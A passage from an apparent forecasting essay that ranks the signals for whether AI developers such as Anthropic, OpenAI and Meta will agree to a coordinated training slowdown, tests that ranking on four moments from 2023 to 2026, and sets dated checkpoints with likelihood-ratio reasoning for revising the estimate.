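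A request for legal clearance can also be weak evidence. Koenig describes a request for a broad exemption, which any company would welcome, including one hoping to coordinate for profit. Such a request might deserve a ratio of 1.5, compared with the illustrative 10 for a request about a specific limit.

The private version of a proposal often reveals more than the public one. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the text soon became public. According to Tech Trenches, the draft let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic policy lead said two days after the first report that the company would update that part. Amodei's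 November essay supports much broader powers and stricter state laws.

The draft and the essay can be consistent. A draft written for a Republican Congress may reflect what could pass, and a company can change its mind in six weeks. A forecaster should still give the draft more weight than the essay when estimating what Anthropic would accept in practice, at least until a bill with the essay's speed limit has a sponsor.

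Lost revenue and diverted staff are the hardest signals to dismiss. Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to safety work would set back a racing company more than a cautious one, and employees would notice if it were false. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that faking a pause would lose Anthropic trust for very minor gains, so it would not do so unless superintelligence was only months away. If that is right, such signals become less reliable as developers come to expect superintelligence soon.

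Even when a developer does show restraint, that is better evidence that it would pause alone than that it would sign an agreement. Meta delayed a model for months and still rejected a pact. Anthropic, however, presents its measures as first steps toward a law that would bind everyone, which suggests that it wants common rules.

### Four moments, tested

The ranking can be applied to four moments when a forecaster might have asked whether a coordinated slowdown was near.

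| Moment | What pointed toward a slowdown | What was missing or pointed the other way | Estimate the ranking suggests | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, the open letter | More than 25,000 signatures in five weeks | No commitment from a leading developer, no talks, no means of verification | Close to the base rate | No pause and no agreement |
| February 2026 | Anthropic was holding back Mythos, though the public didn't know | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and raised $30 billion | Below the base rate | No agreement, but both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work by August |
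| September 2026 | Endorsements, the July attack, a promise to admit evaluators | No terms, no number, opposition from Trump and Meta | Somewhat above the base rate | Voluntary accord; no agreement on pace by December 3 |
| November 2026 | A proposed common measure, a published perplexity record, delayed pretraining | No limit, no enforcer, no compensation | Slightly above September | Not yet known |

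The signature count comes from Metaculus, which treated the 2023 letter as a sign of growing urgency. The letter was the largest public statement of the four and had the least effect on developers, which fits with ranking statements low among the signals.

The most instructive failure of these signals was in February 2026. A forecaster who considered Anthropic's new policy and funding would have expected fewer pauses, but by the end of August the company had stopped some of its training. The policy was a fair guide to what Anthropic would do in a close race, but it could not be used to predict incidents inside the company's own test systems. A forecaster relying on the signals would have been right about an agreement but wrong about pauses.

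In September, a forecaster who counted every signal separately and ignored the listing would have reached 24 percent. One who noticed that the signals had a common cause would have stayed near 14 percent, or 7 percent with a penalty for the listing then in preparation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, described the next eleven weeks as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The question runs to the end of 2027, so none of these estimates has failed yet, but the lack of action in those weeks slightly favors the lower ones.

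November had fewer new endorsements, but OpenAI's common measure and Anthropic's moves ranked higher than any signal from September, although neither company proposed a limit that the other could accept or reject.

Four moments are weak evidence. None led to an agreement by December 3, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have done as well as one with a careful method. Four failures in a row would have a probability of 81 percent (0.95⁴) if the true chance of agreement at each moment was 5 percent, and 55 percent (0.86⁴) if it was 14 percent. The evidence therefore favors the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.5. A ratio of 10 would take about two dozen independent failures, and these four are not independent, since the last three fall in one year and involve the same companies.

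The test also favors the ranking, because the ranking's order is based partly on the events of 2026. A proper test would use only moments after December 3, with the ratios written down beforehand. Nobody can check whether the top-ranked signals appear before an agreement until there has been one.

### Revising on set dates

Forecasters who revise only after dramatic news will overreact to it and miss what failed to happen. Revising on fixed dates helps with both problems, and the next two months offer several. The 308-word White House accord uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. But Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and aim to have board committees review compliance by January 31.

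| Date | What to check | What would raise the estimate | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After December 14 | Whether Anthropic publishes perplexity scores | Scores on test data that rivals share | Continued silence, slightly |
| December 31 | Whether each signatory has hired an auditor | An auditor whose task includes the pace of training | A missed deadline |
| January | Whether Anthropic begins pretraining | A second delay that a rival matches | An early start, slightly |
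| January onward | Bills in the new Congress | A speed limit with sponsors from both parties | A bill limited to disclosure |
| January 31 | Whether board committees have met | Published findings about rivals' common standards | No sign that they met |

If companies meet the accord's deadlines, the probability would rise only slightly, because Meta agreed to those deadlines while rejecting a slowdown. Missing them would lower it by more, since a company that can't hire an auditor on time is unlikely to accept a limit on its training. Bills matter mainly for a separate forecast of the fifth rung, binding law, because the example question counts only limits that companies accept for themselves.

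It helps to write down the likelihood ratio for each outcome before the date arrives, when nobody knows which answer would be convenient. A forecaster can also set a rule for surprises, such as revising the forecast immediately if two developers announce formal talks or one asks for clearance of a specific limit.

Without new evidence, the probability of an agreement by a fixed date falls as that date approaches. If the probability is 7 percent for the 13 months to the end of 2027, and an agreement is equally likely to come in any month, it falls to about 4 percent after six months without one. A forecaster who still says 7 percent in June 2027 now thinks an agreement is more likely in each remaining month, and should be able to name the evidence for that.
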